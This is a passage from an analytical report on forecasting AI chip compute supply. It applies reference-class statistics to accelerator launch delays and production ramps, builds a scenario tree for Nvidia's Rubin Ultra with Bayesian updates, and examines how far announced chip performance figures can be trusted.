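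British rail projects come closer to testing how well uplifts work in practice. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that final costs exceeded estimates by only 7% on average when the estimates included the uplifts and contingencies then in force. There is less evidence on schedules. The Department's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) set no uplifts for duration because there were not enough data. None of these studies covers computer chips.

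### The choice of class

The most serious objection to the method is that the forecaster chooses the class, and that choice largely determines the answer. The Department for Transport's 2020 update shows how much the choice can matter. The last column below takes each class's 80th percentile, the overrun that 80% of projects did not exceed, and applies it to a chip announced two years ahead.

| Class | Projects | Median schedule overrun | 80th percentile | Delay on a two-year plan at the 80th percentile |
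|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and other rolling stock | 20 | 0% | 0% | None |
| IT projects, worldwide | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 14 months |
| Rail lines | 133 | 20% | 61% | 15 months |
| IT projects, UK only | 36 | 51% | 140% | 34 months |

A forecaster could argue for either of the first two classes or for the last. Like accelerators, rolling stock is complex equipment that experienced manufacturers sell to repeat customers, but its technology is more mature. A new chip involves as much novelty as an IT project, but a government department replacing its software is hardly comparable to Nvidia. Depending on the class chosen, the forecaster could use existing figures to justify anything from no delay to almost three years.

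Kahneman and Tversky recognised that a broad reference class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may mix unlike cases, while a narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may not contain the full range of outcomes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of class "both art and science".

A class made up only of accelerators is narrower than any of these, but it has the same problem. Of its 14 outcomes, 36% were late or cancelled. Only four of the promises came 18 months or more before the window closed: Intel's for Ponte Vecchio and Falcon Shores, Nvidia's for Rubin and AMD's for the MI350 series. Intel missed both of its promises, while Nvidia and AMD kept theirs.

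A roadmap consists mostly of long-range promises, so a forecaster would naturally use them as the reference class, but four cases from three companies are too few to support a percentage.

### Three ways to use the record

The simplest haircut is a fixed number of months. To calculate one, a forecaster needs a delay for each late product, but the record gives only ranges for some. The calculations below use the lowest values consistent with the reports for Nvidia's DGX H100 server (3 months) and Microsoft's Maia 200 (6 months), and the middle of the range for Blackwell (4.5 months). Ponte Vecchio counts as 18 months late, and the nine products that arrived on time count as zero. The mean delay across all 13 products is 2.4 months.

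Adding 2.4 months to every date corrects the average but doesn't match any actual product, since each of the 13 was either on time or at least three months late. The median delay is zero, so a forecaster who used it would make no correction. De Reyck and colleagues preferred the mean to the median for economic appraisals because the distributions are lopsided and the median ignores the size of the worst overruns.

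A second option is to keep the whole empirical distribution, as Flyvbjerg does for roads. In a class of 172 road projects, half of the estimates needed an uplift of more than 15%, and a fifth needed more than 32%. A sponsor with many projects can budget for the 15% uplift, because savings on one project offset overruns on another, while a sponsor with a single project may want the 32% uplift. A compute forecaster doesn't need to pick one percentile and can use the full distribution in the next calculation.

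The empirical distribution cannot produce a delay that has not happened before. A fitted curve can. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the normal bell curve, suits delays because it excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. It also excludes zero, so it needs a separate probability of no delay:

- with probability 9/13, or 69%, the product is on time;
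- with probability 4/13, or 31%, it is late, and the length of the delay follows a lognormal curve.

The curve for the four delays has a median of 6.2 months, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.77, so about two thirds of delays should fall between 2.9 and 13 months. The table compares the three options for a product that eventually ships.

| Haircut in months | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 18 months |
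|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0% |
| Empirical | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 18 | 0% |
| Lognormal plus chance of no delay | 0 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 13 | 2.5% |

The second and third options agree up to the 80th percentile. Beyond it, the empirical distribution jumps from 6 to 18 months because the record contains no delays in between, and the lognormal curve fills the gap. The curve is better for a simulation, but its smoothness comes from its assumed shape.

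All of these delays count from the last day of the announced window. A forecaster who adds them to the middle of "second half of 2027" will place the product three months too early.

### Products that have not shipped, and products that never will

A product that has missed its planned launch date but not yet shipped still provides information about delays. If it is six months overdue, its final delay will be more than six months. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such products out biases the record towards short delays, because products with long delays are more likely to be still unshipped when the record is compiled.

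Suppose companies promise ten chips for the same day. Five arrive on time, three arrive three months late, and two will arrive a year late. Six months after the promised day, a forecaster who averages only the eight finished chips gets an average delay of 1.1 months. The true average is 3.3 months. Counting the two missing chips as six months late gives 2.1 months, which is still too low but can be used as a lower limit.

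A fitted curve can use censored cases directly, because fitting means choosing the curve that makes the observed record most probable. A chip that shipped d months late contributes the probability density at d, and a chip still missing after c months contributes the probability of a delay longer than c. The second rule also suits the DGX H100 and Maia 200, whose delays are known only to be at least 3 and 6 months, respectively. If both delays were actually twice these minimums, the median delay among late products would rise from 6.2 to 8.7 months.

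The Rubin Ultra chip and its Kyber rack add nothing yet, because their window runs to the end of 2027.

Cancelled products, such as Intel's Falcon Shores, need separate treatment from censored ones, which will ship eventually. Excluding Falcon Shores leaves the mean delay at 2.4 months, while entering it as an arbitrary five-year delay raises the mean to 6.5 months. Neither mean is very informative, so it is better to give the forecast three branches: 64% on time, 29% late and 7% cancelled. In the cancelled branch, the chip never contributes any compute.

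The 7% comes from one case in 14, so even if the cases are independent, a 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to about 30%.

### One company's record and the industry's

Should a forecast for Amazon use Amazon's record or everyone's? Amazon has two outcomes, both on time, and a failure rate of zero is not believable on that evidence. The industry's 36% ignores the possibility that Amazon really is more careful. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the company's own record as it grows:

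pooled rate = (company's failures + m × industry rate) / (company's outcomes + m)

Here m is the weight given to the industry's record, measured in cases. It is larger when companies are more alike. The table uses m = 6 and counts cancellations as failures.

| Company | Failures / outcomes | Own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0 / 2 | 0% | 27% |
| AMD | 0 / 2 | 0% | 27% |
| Nvidia | 2 / 6 | 33% | 35% |
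| Microsoft | 1 / 1 | 100% | 45% |
| Intel | 2 / 3 | 67% | 46% |

Pooling shrinks the range across companies from 100 percentage points to 19. The value of m is a judgement, because 14 outcomes are too few to show how much the companies truly differ. With m = 2, Amazon's pooled rate would be 18%, and with m = 20 it would be 32%. Nvidia's six outcomes also provide less information than six independent ones would, since two of them come from the Blackwell launch.

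The same logic applies to inside information about one product. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving an expert's estimate towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates predict outcomes:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

The correlation between an expert's past estimates and the outcomes is ρ. Where no record exists, one suggested method is to ask how often the expert would rank two cases correctly. An expert who is right in 80% of pairs gets a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If that expert expects a rack to be 12 months late and the class average is 2.4 months, the corrected estimate is 2.4 + 0.6 × (12 − 2.4) ≈ 8.2 months. This is only a rough guide, because the formula suits bell-shaped quantities better than delays with a large spike at zero.

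Their companion rule for ranges is that, under standard assumptions, the interval for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for its class. At ρ = 0.4, which would be a useful degree of foresight, it is still 92% as wide. A forecaster with good supply-chain sources can therefore shift the central estimate, but has little reason to publish a range much narrower than the one derived from past chips.

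### The tail of a small sample

Rare long delays cause the largest forecast errors, and a short record may not contain any. The true 90th percentile is the delay that one product in ten will exceed, so each past case has a 90% chance of falling below it. With ten independent cases, the chance that even the longest delay falls below it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

With the 13 shipped products used here, there is a 25% chance that none falls beyond the true 90th percentile. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 cases, or 59 for the 95th percentile. The Department for Transport's 2020 update says 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for "meaningful insights". That is reasonable for a median, but with 20 cases there is still a 12% chance that none falls beyond the true 90th percentile. De Reyck and colleagues thought the update's claim needed support from a comparison of past forecasts with final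 costs.

The lognormal curve above still depends on only four delays, too few to estimate their spread well. A 90% interval for the standard deviation of the logarithms runs from 0.48 to 2.2. With the median held at 6.2 months, the 95th percentile of the haircut could lie anywhere between 10 and 56 months, a range that the single figure of 13 months in the earlier table does not show. A careful simulation draws a new spread from the interval for the standard deviation in each run, which makes very long delays more common than the best-fitting curve implies.

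### When a product is already late

The haircut changes once a product's window closes without a shipment. A delay of zero, which had been the most likely outcome, is no longer possible, and the expected delay for a product that eventually ships rises from about two and a half months to about eight. The chance of cancellation also rises, from 7% to 20%, because Intel cancelled one of the five products that missed their window.

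As the months pass, the forecaster removes the part of the curve that time has ruled out and rescales the rest. For a product that is already t months late, the chance of a total delay longer than x is:

P(delay > x, given delay > t) = P(delay > x) / P(delay > t)

The fitted curve then gives these median waits for products that do ship:

| Months late so far | Median further wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 months |
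| 3 | 4.3 months |
| 6 | 4.2 months |
| 12 | 4.8 months |
| 18 | 5.5 months |

The expected remaining wait falls at first and then rises as the delay lengthens. A year's delay suggests a serious problem, so the product is unlikely to ship soon. A forecaster who subtracts the months already gone from the original six-month estimate will underestimate the wait in cases of long delay, which matter most.

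A new date from the company is better evidence than the passage of time, but it needs its own haircut because the company may miss it too. Nvidia kept to its revised Blackwell schedule of August 2024, but Intel did not keep to its revised date for Falcon Shores.

### From months to compute

A delay in months has to become a loss of compute before it can enter a forecast. The simplest conversion assumes that all supply grows by a constant factor G each year. If supply at date T is S(T), a shift of d years means that the world has at T what it should have had d years earlier:

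delayed supply at T = S(T − d) = S(T) × G^(−d)

The share left is therefore G^(−d). Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a half-year delay leaves 3.3^(−0.5), or about 55%. Dean's forecast implies slower growth, by a factor of 2.5 during 2027, from 40 to 100 million H100-equivalents.

| Delay to all supply | Share left at G = 3.3 | Share left at G = 2.5 |
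|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 93% |
| 3 months | 74% | 80% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% |
| 18 months | 17% | 25% |

A forecaster who expects faster growth should apply a larger haircut for the same delay, because each month of delay removes a larger share of the forecast compute.

Putting the mean delay into this formula overstates the mean loss, because the first six months of delay remove 45% of planned compute and the next six remove only another 25%. If no delay and a one-year delay are equally likely, the mean delay is six months, and the formula gives 55% of planned compute. The true mean is halfway between 100% and 30%, or 65%. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which applies because G^(−d) is a convex function of d.

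For the 13 shipped accelerators, converting the mean delay of 2.4 months gives a loss of 21% at G = 3.3. Converting each delay separately and then averaging gives 15%, and this is the correct order. The order doesn't matter for percentiles, because a longer delay always means less compute. The 90th percentile of the empirical delays, six months, converts directly to the 10th percentile of compute, 55% of plan.

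The formula assumes that every chip in the world slips by the same amount and that no other chips replace the delayed ones. The recorded delays are for single products, so applying them to all supply overstates the lost compute. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of total computing capacity in Epoch AI's data. If its entire supply slipped by half a year while its rivals kept to their plans, the world would lose about 27% of planned compute instead of 45%. The loss would be smaller still if the delay affected only one Nvidia generation and buyers took older chips in the meantime, so the shares in the table are closer to a worst case for each delay than to an expected outcome.

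## How should the timing of a production ramp be modelled?

Nvidia shipped its first Rubin systems inside the announced window, so the chip counts as on time. But TrendForce's April 2026 market forecast, *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments*, implied that Nvidia would ship about a quarter fewer Rubin chips that year than TrendForce had previously expected. To forecast how much compute a chip will add, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how quickly output rises and how many older chips buyers install in the meantime, as well as when shipments start.

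### The shape of a ramp

Output of a new chip tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while the factories raise the yield and fix early faults, then quickly, and it levels off when some part of the supply chain reaches its capacity. A logistic curve describes this with three numbers:

output at time t = V / (1 + 19^(1 − (t − s)/h))

V is the final monthly volume. The start date s is when output reaches 5% of V, and h is the time from s until output reaches 50% of V. Output reaches 95% of V at s + 2h.

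Long after the ramp, total output since launch is close to V × (t − s − h). Adding a month to h therefore reduces long-run output by as many chips as starting a month late. A forecaster looking several years ahead mainly needs the date of half volume, s + h, and the final volume, V.

The shape of the ramp curve matters more when the forecast date is near. Suppose a chip starts production on 1 July and follows an S-shaped ramp to a final volume of 100,000 units a month, reaching half that volume after three months. It produces about 300,000 units by the end of December, half of what an immediate start at full volume would give. If the start slips by one month, the total falls to about 208,000, a loss of 31%. With an immediate start at full volume, the same slip would reduce the total by only 17%. A year later, the slip reduces the cumulative total on the S-shaped ramp by about 7%.

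### A rough fit to Blackwell

Epoch AI gives two figures for the start of the Blackwell ramp. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about 33% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and made up "nearly 70%" of data-center compute revenue in the next quarter. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because compute revenue excludes networking equipment. Compute was about 89% of data-center revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, so if all $11 billion was compute revenue, Blackwell's share of compute revenue in the earlier quarter would be about 37%.

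Two data points cannot determine three parameters, so the forecaster has to assume a value for one of them. The table uses an assumed final share of compute revenue and places each quarter's figure at the middle of the quarter.

| Assumed final share | Date of half that share | Time from 5% to half | Implied start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mid-December 2024 | 4.2 months | Mid-August 2024 |
| 90% | Early January 2025 | 5.5 months | Mid-July 2024 |
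| 100% | Mid-January 2025 | 6.4 months | Early July 2024 |

The dates of half volume agree to within about a month, but the implied start dates are all too early, since Nvidia says the production ramp began no earlier than late October. The real ramp was therefore steeper at first than a logistic curve allows. If the start is fixed at late October and the curve is averaged over each quarter, the ramp reaches half volume after only about six weeks, and the final share is near 70%.

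One possible reason is that Nvidia's other suppliers kept preparing while it corrected the chip's mask, so output rose quickly once good chips arrived. If that is common, late chips tend to have shorter ramps, and a model that draws s and h independently will overstate the effect of delay. One launch is too little evidence to settle this. For a new Nvidia generation, any value of h from six weeks to six months is defensible.

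A chip's share of revenue also differs from its share of compute. At Epoch AI's estimated average prices, Blackwell's 37% of compute revenue corresponds to about 31% of units, if the rest of the revenue came from H100s and H200s. If a Blackwell package provides as much compute as about 2.5 H100s, those units supplied just over half of the new compute.

Sales of an older chip do not necessarily decline steadily as a new one ramps up. Hopper sales increased again in the quarter after Blackwell reached nearly 70%. The available figures for four ramps differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things.

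| Chip | Early quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Shipments began by October 2022 | H100 revenue "much higher" than the A100's |
| Blackwell | About 33% of data-center revenue | Nearly 70% of compute revenue |
| Blackwell Ultra | Perhaps half of Blackwell sales | Two-thirds of Blackwell sales |
| Rubin | Just under 19% of data-center revenue | Not yet reported |

Blackwell Ultra took over quickly, as one would expect of an update that used existing racks and production lines.

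### Rubin's smaller share of 2026

In its April forecast, TrendForce lowered Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 shipments of high-end GPUs from 29% to 22%. It gave four causes:

- Rubin's new memory, HBM4, needed time for validation, the testing that comes before volume use.
- The systems had to move from one generation of Nvidia's network hardware, CX8, to the next, CX9.
- They used much more power.
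- Their more advanced liquid cooling needed further work.

TrendForce also reduced Hopper's share from 10% to 7%, because H200 shipments depended on US-China relations. Blackwell's share rose from 61% to 71%. Expected growth in total shipments barely changed, from 26.8% to about 26%. The next table converts these shares into units, with Nvidia's 2025 shipments set to 100.

| | Earlier forecast | April forecast | Change |
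|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 | −9.1 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 | +12.1 |
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 | −3.9 |
| Total | 126.8 | 126.0 | −0.8 |

TrendForce thus expected extra Blackwell chips to replace about 94% of the missing Rubin and Hopper units. If one Rubin provides as much compute as 2.5 Blackwells, and one Hopper as much as 0.4, the revision cuts total units by less than 1% but total compute by about 7%.

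Suppliers were more confident by June. Lee (2026), in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*, reported that server makers expected an upswing from the third quarter, and Rubin shipments did begin then. In the quarter to 25 October, Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware.

Nvidia called Rubin's ramp the fastest product ramp in its history. That is true in dollars, since Rubin brought in more than the $11 billion Blackwell earned in its first quarter. But Nvidia's data-center business had more than tripled between the two launches, and Rubin made up a much smaller share of it than Blackwell had.

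Vera Rubin's share of units was probably smaller than its share of revenue. UDN's *TrendForce：輝達AI機櫃世代交替 2027年NVL72產值突破7100億美元*, a Taiwanese news report, cites TrendForce's estimate that Vera Rubin systems sell for about twice the price of the GB300 systems they replace. At that ratio, 19% of revenue is about 10% of units.

Even 22% of the year's units now looks high. Rubin shipments started in August at the earliest, so most of the GPUs Nvidia ships in November and December would have to be Rubins to reach that share. TrendForce may count chips before server makers assemble them, in which case its figure would be ahead of Rubin's share of Nvidia's revenue.

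Next quarter's results should show how steep the ramp is. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, and NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes Kress as saying that Rubin's continued ramp would drive the growth. If other sales stayed flat, Rubin would earn about $34 billion, or 26% of revenue. Blackwell's share rose much faster in its second quarter. A larger Rubin share would require Blackwell sales to fall, and Nvidia has little reason to let that happen while it can sell everything it makes.

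### How much can older chips replace?

When a new chip is late, buyers may install more of the old one. Suppose a company plans to ship 25 packages a quarter and to switch in the third quarter to a new chip that is 2.5 times as powerful. The table shows the effect of a one-quarter delay in the new chip, with compute measured in units of one old package.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
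| As planned | 25 | 25 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 175 | |
| One quarter late, old chip fills the gap | 25 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 | 137.5 | 21% |
| One quarter late, nothing fills the gap | 25 | 25 | 0 | 62.5 | 112.5 | 36% |

If old chips fill a fraction f of the gap, the loss is 25 × (2.5 − f) out of 175. Complete substitution recovers 40% of the compute planned for the missing quarter, because each old chip does 40% of the work of a new one, and this share would be smaller if the new chip were more powerful.

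TrendForce's figures imply an f of about 0.94, which gives a loss of 22% in this example. A later revision by the bank Nomura suggests a lower value. *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026) reports that Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin chips from 2.02 million to 1.63 million and its estimate for all NVL72 racks from 62,000 to 60,000. If all the missing chips had been meant for 72-GPU racks, the rack estimate would have fallen by about 5,400 without substitution. It fell by 2,000, which implies an f of about 0.63 and a loss of 27%. Both values of f come from forecasts, and neither firm published a measured rate of substitution.

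Several things can keep f below one. TSMC makes Blackwell on a 4-nanometer-class process and Rubin on a 3-nanometer-class process, so it cannot turn a wafer started for Rubin into Blackwell chips. Making extra Blackwells requires free capacity on the older lines, and a new wafer takes months to process. If Nvidia learns of a fault ten weeks before the planned launch, as may happen with a problem like Blackwell's, extra wafers ordered that day will arrive too late to fill the first quarter of the gap.

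Memory creates a similar problem, because Rubin uses HBM4 and Blackwell Ultra uses the older HBM3E. Nvidia can't use HBM4 stacks it has already bought to build Blackwell chips, although memory makers can shift some wafer capacity between the two types with enough notice.

Committed orders can speed up or slow the shift to a new generation. By late October 2026 Nvidia had agreed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that multiyear memory purchases accounted for most of the increase. Of the total, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following fiscal year. These contracts secure supply and may also commit suppliers to making parts for the new generation. Customers' orders for older products slow the shift because they keep the older lines busy. TrendForce expected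 existing orders to support shipments of the GB200 and B200 through the second half of 2026, even though the GB300 had overtaken them.

Some customers may wait for the new chip. After TrendForce's April forecast, Network World's *Nvidia Rubin GPUs may be delayed* (2026) quoted Manish Rawat, an analyst at TechInsights, who expected the largest cloud companies to keep Blackwell in use for longer. He also expected some purchases to move to later quarters, orders to surge once Rubin became widely available, and more buyers to turn to AMD and custom chips. A sale that moves to AMD is lost to Nvidia but still adds to the world's compute, so f should be higher in a world forecast than in a forecast for one company.

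Waiting for a new chip reduces total compute only if nobody else buys the old one. NDTV Profit reported that supply still limited Nvidia's sales in November 2026, when Kress said demand far exceeded supply. In such a shortage, a customer who postpones an order frees chips for another buyer, but in a weaker market those chips would go unsold. A forecaster should therefore lower f in any scenario where demand falls.

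### A scenario tree for Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra is planned for the second half of 2027, but its timing depends on the chip, its rack and its memory. A scenario tree branches on each of these three and gives every branch a probability conditional on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of its final outcome, called a leaf.

The inputs below are invented for illustration, although the evidence constrains some of them.

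- **Plan:** Nvidia ships 50,000 and 150,000 Rubin Ultra packages in the last two quarters of 2027, then 200,000, 250,000, 275,000 and 275,000 in the quarters of 2028. That makes 200,000 in 2027 and 1 million in 2028.
- **Chip:** the chance that it is late is 40%, a little above the 36% of products in the record that were late or cancelled. A late chip arrives two quarters after the plan. Regular Rubin packages fill 75% of the gap, and each has 0.8 times the compute of a Rubin Ultra.
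- **Rack:** the new Kyber rack misses 2027 with a probability of 30% if the chip is on time and 55% if the chip is late. Nvidia then uses the older Oberon rack, and 5% of the planned compute is lost because some buyers wait.
- **Memory:** supply is short with a probability of 50% if the chip is on time and 70% if it is late, whichever rack Nvidia uses. A shortage removes 20% of the packages.

The small volume for 2027 is consistent with TrendForce's forecast, as reported by UDN. TrendForce expected GB300 demand to last into the first half of that year and the regular Rubin rack to lead shipments after that. It expected Rubin Ultra's share to stay low because Nvidia had not settled the product's memory or server design.

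The factor of 0.8 reflects the reported switch from a four-die to a two-die Rubin Ultra. The regular Rubin also has two dies, so it should be a fairly close substitute. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that Nvidia plans to sell more of these systems in Oberon racks to cover the shortfall. A regular Rubin might have supplied only 0.4 times the compute of the four-die version, so a delay would have reduced the compute supply more.

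Memory is the least certain input. UDN's *集邦：2027年DRAM供給持續緊張 輝達評估下調Rubin Ultra HBM配置* reports that TrendForce expected HBM bit shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer stacks of HBM4E, an improved form of HBM4, for Rubin Ultra. From the third quarter of 2026 it was also considering eight-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4.

An eight-layer stack needs two-thirds as many memory dies as a twelve-layer one, so the same supply of dies can equip 1.5 times as many GPUs. Nvidia could respond to a shortage by reducing the memory on each GPU instead of the number of GPUs. The 20% loss is for a case in which Nvidia does some of both. Li (2026) noted in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that such a redesign could make cloud providers reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. A count in H100e would not include that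 effect.

The eight leaves follow from these inputs. Compute is in thousands of Rubin Ultra packages or their equivalent, counted at shipment.

| Chip | Rack | Memory | Probability | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | New | Full | 21.0% | 200 | 1,000 |
| On time | New | Short | 21.0% | 160 | 800 |
| On time | Older | Full | 9.0% | 190 | 950 |
| On time | Older | Short | 9.0% | 152 | 760 |
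| Late | New | Full | 5.4% | 120 | 860 |
| Late | New | Short | 12.6% | 96 | 688 |
| Late | Older | Full | 6.6% | 114 | 817 |
| Late | Older | Short | 15.4% | 91 | 654 |

For example, the probability in the last row is 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.70. Its 2028 compute starts with the 650,000 Rubin Ultras that a late ramp still delivers. Regular Rubins fill 75% of the other 350,000 places, each counting as 0.8 of an Ultra, which adds the equivalent of 210,000 Ultras. The total of 860,000 is then multiplied by 0.95 for the older rack and by 0.8 for the memory shortage.

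The mean is 147,000 for 2027, or 73% of the plan, with a standard deviation of 41,000. For 2028 it is 820,000, or 82% of the plan, with a standard deviation of 124,000. The standard deviation falls from 28% to 15% of the mean because a two-quarter delay matters less as the ramp proceeds.

The most important factor also changes between 2027 and 2028. In 2027, an on-time chip adds 77,000 to the expected total compared with a late one, while full memory supply adds 48,000 compared with a shortage. In 2028, memory makes the larger difference, at 212,000 compared with 167,000 for the chip's timing. A laboratory should therefore pay more attention to news about the chip when planning for late 2027, and to the memory makers when planning for 2028.

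The order of the branches doesn't affect the result, provided the probabilities are consistent. Someone who knows the memory market well could start with the memory branch. The same inputs imply a 48% chance of a late chip if memory is in short supply and a 29% chance if it is not. Checking the probabilities in both directions is useful, because a forecaster who finds either number absurd has to change the inputs.

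### Updating a branch

News about one part of the plan changes the probabilities of the branches, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the news if the event is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is false.

Before any report, the tree gives Kyber a 40% chance of missing 2027. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would miss 2027, and Nvidia denied the report (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026). If a report this specific appears in 30% of cases where a rack is badly late and in 4% of cases where it is not, its likelihood ratio is 7.5. If Nvidia would deny every false report and 80% of true ones, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and the combined ratio is 6.

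A 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by 6 gives 4 to 1, so the probability of a delay rises to 80%.

The resulting probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is a judgement. A ratio of 3 would give 67%, and a ratio of 12 would give 89%. An article that only repeats the SemiAnalysis claim has a ratio close to 1, so treating it as independent evidence with another ratio of 6 would wrongly raise the probability to 96%.

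If the report depends only on the state of the rack, the forecaster doubles the probability of every leaf with an older rack and divides the probability of every leaf with a new rack by three. This also raises the chance of a late chip from 40% to 50%, because the forecaster assumed that the two delays tend to occur together. Expected compute falls by 7% in 2027, to 136,000, and by 4% in 2028, to 787,000.

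The rack alone accounts for a fall in expected compute of only about 2% in each year. The rest of the fall depends on whether a rack delay is a sign of trouble with the chip. A forecaster who agrees with the supply-chain sources cited by Tu and sees no such link should give the rack the same 40% chance of delay in both chip branches. The SemiAnalysis report would then have little effect on expected compute. The case for a link is that Nvidia has already redesigned both Rubin Ultra and its systems, and a further change to one could delay the other.

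### Trees and continuous simulation

A forecaster could instead run a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the delay, the ramp time and the supply of memory from continuous distributions. A tree has the advantage of attaching each probability to a named event. A reader who thinks 40% is too high for a late chip can change that number and recalculate the total, and can see which branch a news report concerns.

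A tree also makes it harder to overlook dependence between inputs. If the chip, rack and memory were independent, with the same overall probabilities, the worst leaf would have a 9% chance instead of 15%, and the standard deviation for 2028 would fall from 124,000 to 111,000. A simulation can include the same dependence, but only if someone builds it in. Many simple simulations draw every input separately, which implicitly treats them as independent.

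The tree's main weakness is in the tails. Its lowest leaf for 2028 is 654,000, with a probability of 15%, and its highest is 1 million, with a probability of 21%, so a 90% interval covers the whole tree. The tree assigns zero probability to any outcome below the lowest leaf because it assumes that every late chip is exactly two quarters late.

The record of past delays supports a much wider spread. A lognormal curve fitted to that record puts about one in five late products more than a year behind schedule. If Rubin Ultra has a 40% chance of being late, it would have an 8% chance of a delay that long. A one-year delay would reduce 2028 compute to 680,000 without rack or memory problems, and to 517,000 with both.

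Replacing the fixed delay with the lognormal curve, and changing nothing else, lowers the 5th percentile for 2028 from 654,000 to about 520,000. About 15% of outcomes now fall below the tree's lowest leaf. The ratio of the 90% interval's upper end to its lower end grows from 1.5 to 1.9. The upper end would probably move too if supply were also continuous, since Nvidia could ship more than it planned.

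Adding more branches can partly fix this. The extended Pearson–Tukey rule replaces a continuous distribution with its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, weighted at 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. For the delay of a late chip, these values are about 1.7, 6.2 and 22 months. Their weighted mean is 8.3 months, which matches the mean of the full curve. The original branch assumed six months. In the 22-month branch, no Rubin Ultra ships before 2029, so for 2028 the delay is equivalent to cancellation. With a short memory supply and the older rack, 2028 compute falls to 456,000.

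But event trees grow quickly, since three yes-or-no questions need up to seven probabilities and ten need up to 1,023. Nobody can estimate that many with care, and a forecast of world compute involves dozens of chips. A practical compromise is to keep a small tree for events such as a cancelled rack or a memory shortage and simulate the rest. Each simulation run picks one path through the tree, then draws the delay, ramp time and final volume from distributions chosen for that path.

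## How far can announced performance be trusted?

The scenario tree for Rubin Ultra produced a package count. To convert that count into compute, a forecaster multiplies it by the performance of one package. Before a chip ships, the performance figure usually comes from the chip's maker.

Nvidia now lists Rubin at 17.5 petaflops of dense 8-bit arithmetic, or 8.8 H100e. The 50-petaflop headline figure suggested 25 H100e because it counts 4-bit operations, which run at twice the 8-bit rate, and includes a speed-up of about 1.4 times from skipping zeros.

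*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that the speed of Nvidia's Rubin accelerator depends on how many zeros are in the data. Nvidia used to double its advertised rates for data in which half of the values are zero. Programmers mostly ignored the feature, because forcing values to zero made models less accurate. Rubin's hardware instead skips zeros that are already in the data, so it approaches 50 petaflops when there are many of them but reaches only 35 when there are none. Many engineers doubt that the new method will work well either.

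Even "8-bit" performance is ambiguous for Rubin. The server maker Gigabyte lists a 72-GPU rack at 1,260 quadrillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers, but only 18 quadrillion for 8-bit integers. Using the integer rate, one Rubin GPU would be worth 0.13 H100e. All 8-bit rates below are for dense floating-point arithmetic.

### From announcement to product

The table compares the first published specifications of three chips with the latest ones.

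| Chip | Specification | First figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, eight-GPU server | 8-bit rate | 4.5 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops | None |
| | Memory | 192 GB | 180 GB | −6% |
| | Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s | −4% |
| Nvidia Rubin, NVL72 rack | 8-bit rate | 16.7 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | +5% |
| | Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | None |
| | Memory bandwidth | 13 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | +48% |
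| AMD MI455X | Memory bandwidth | 19.6 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | +19% |

The B200's first figures come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* and from Tom's Hardware. The later ones come from Lenovo Press, which describes the version in Lenovo's servers. Nvidia seems to have published two memory capacities for the chip at the same time, so the lower one may not be a later cut. The March 2024 Nvidia specifications published by The FPS Review already listed "up to 1.4TB" for the eight-GPU board, although eight chips with 192 GB each would have 1.5 TB.

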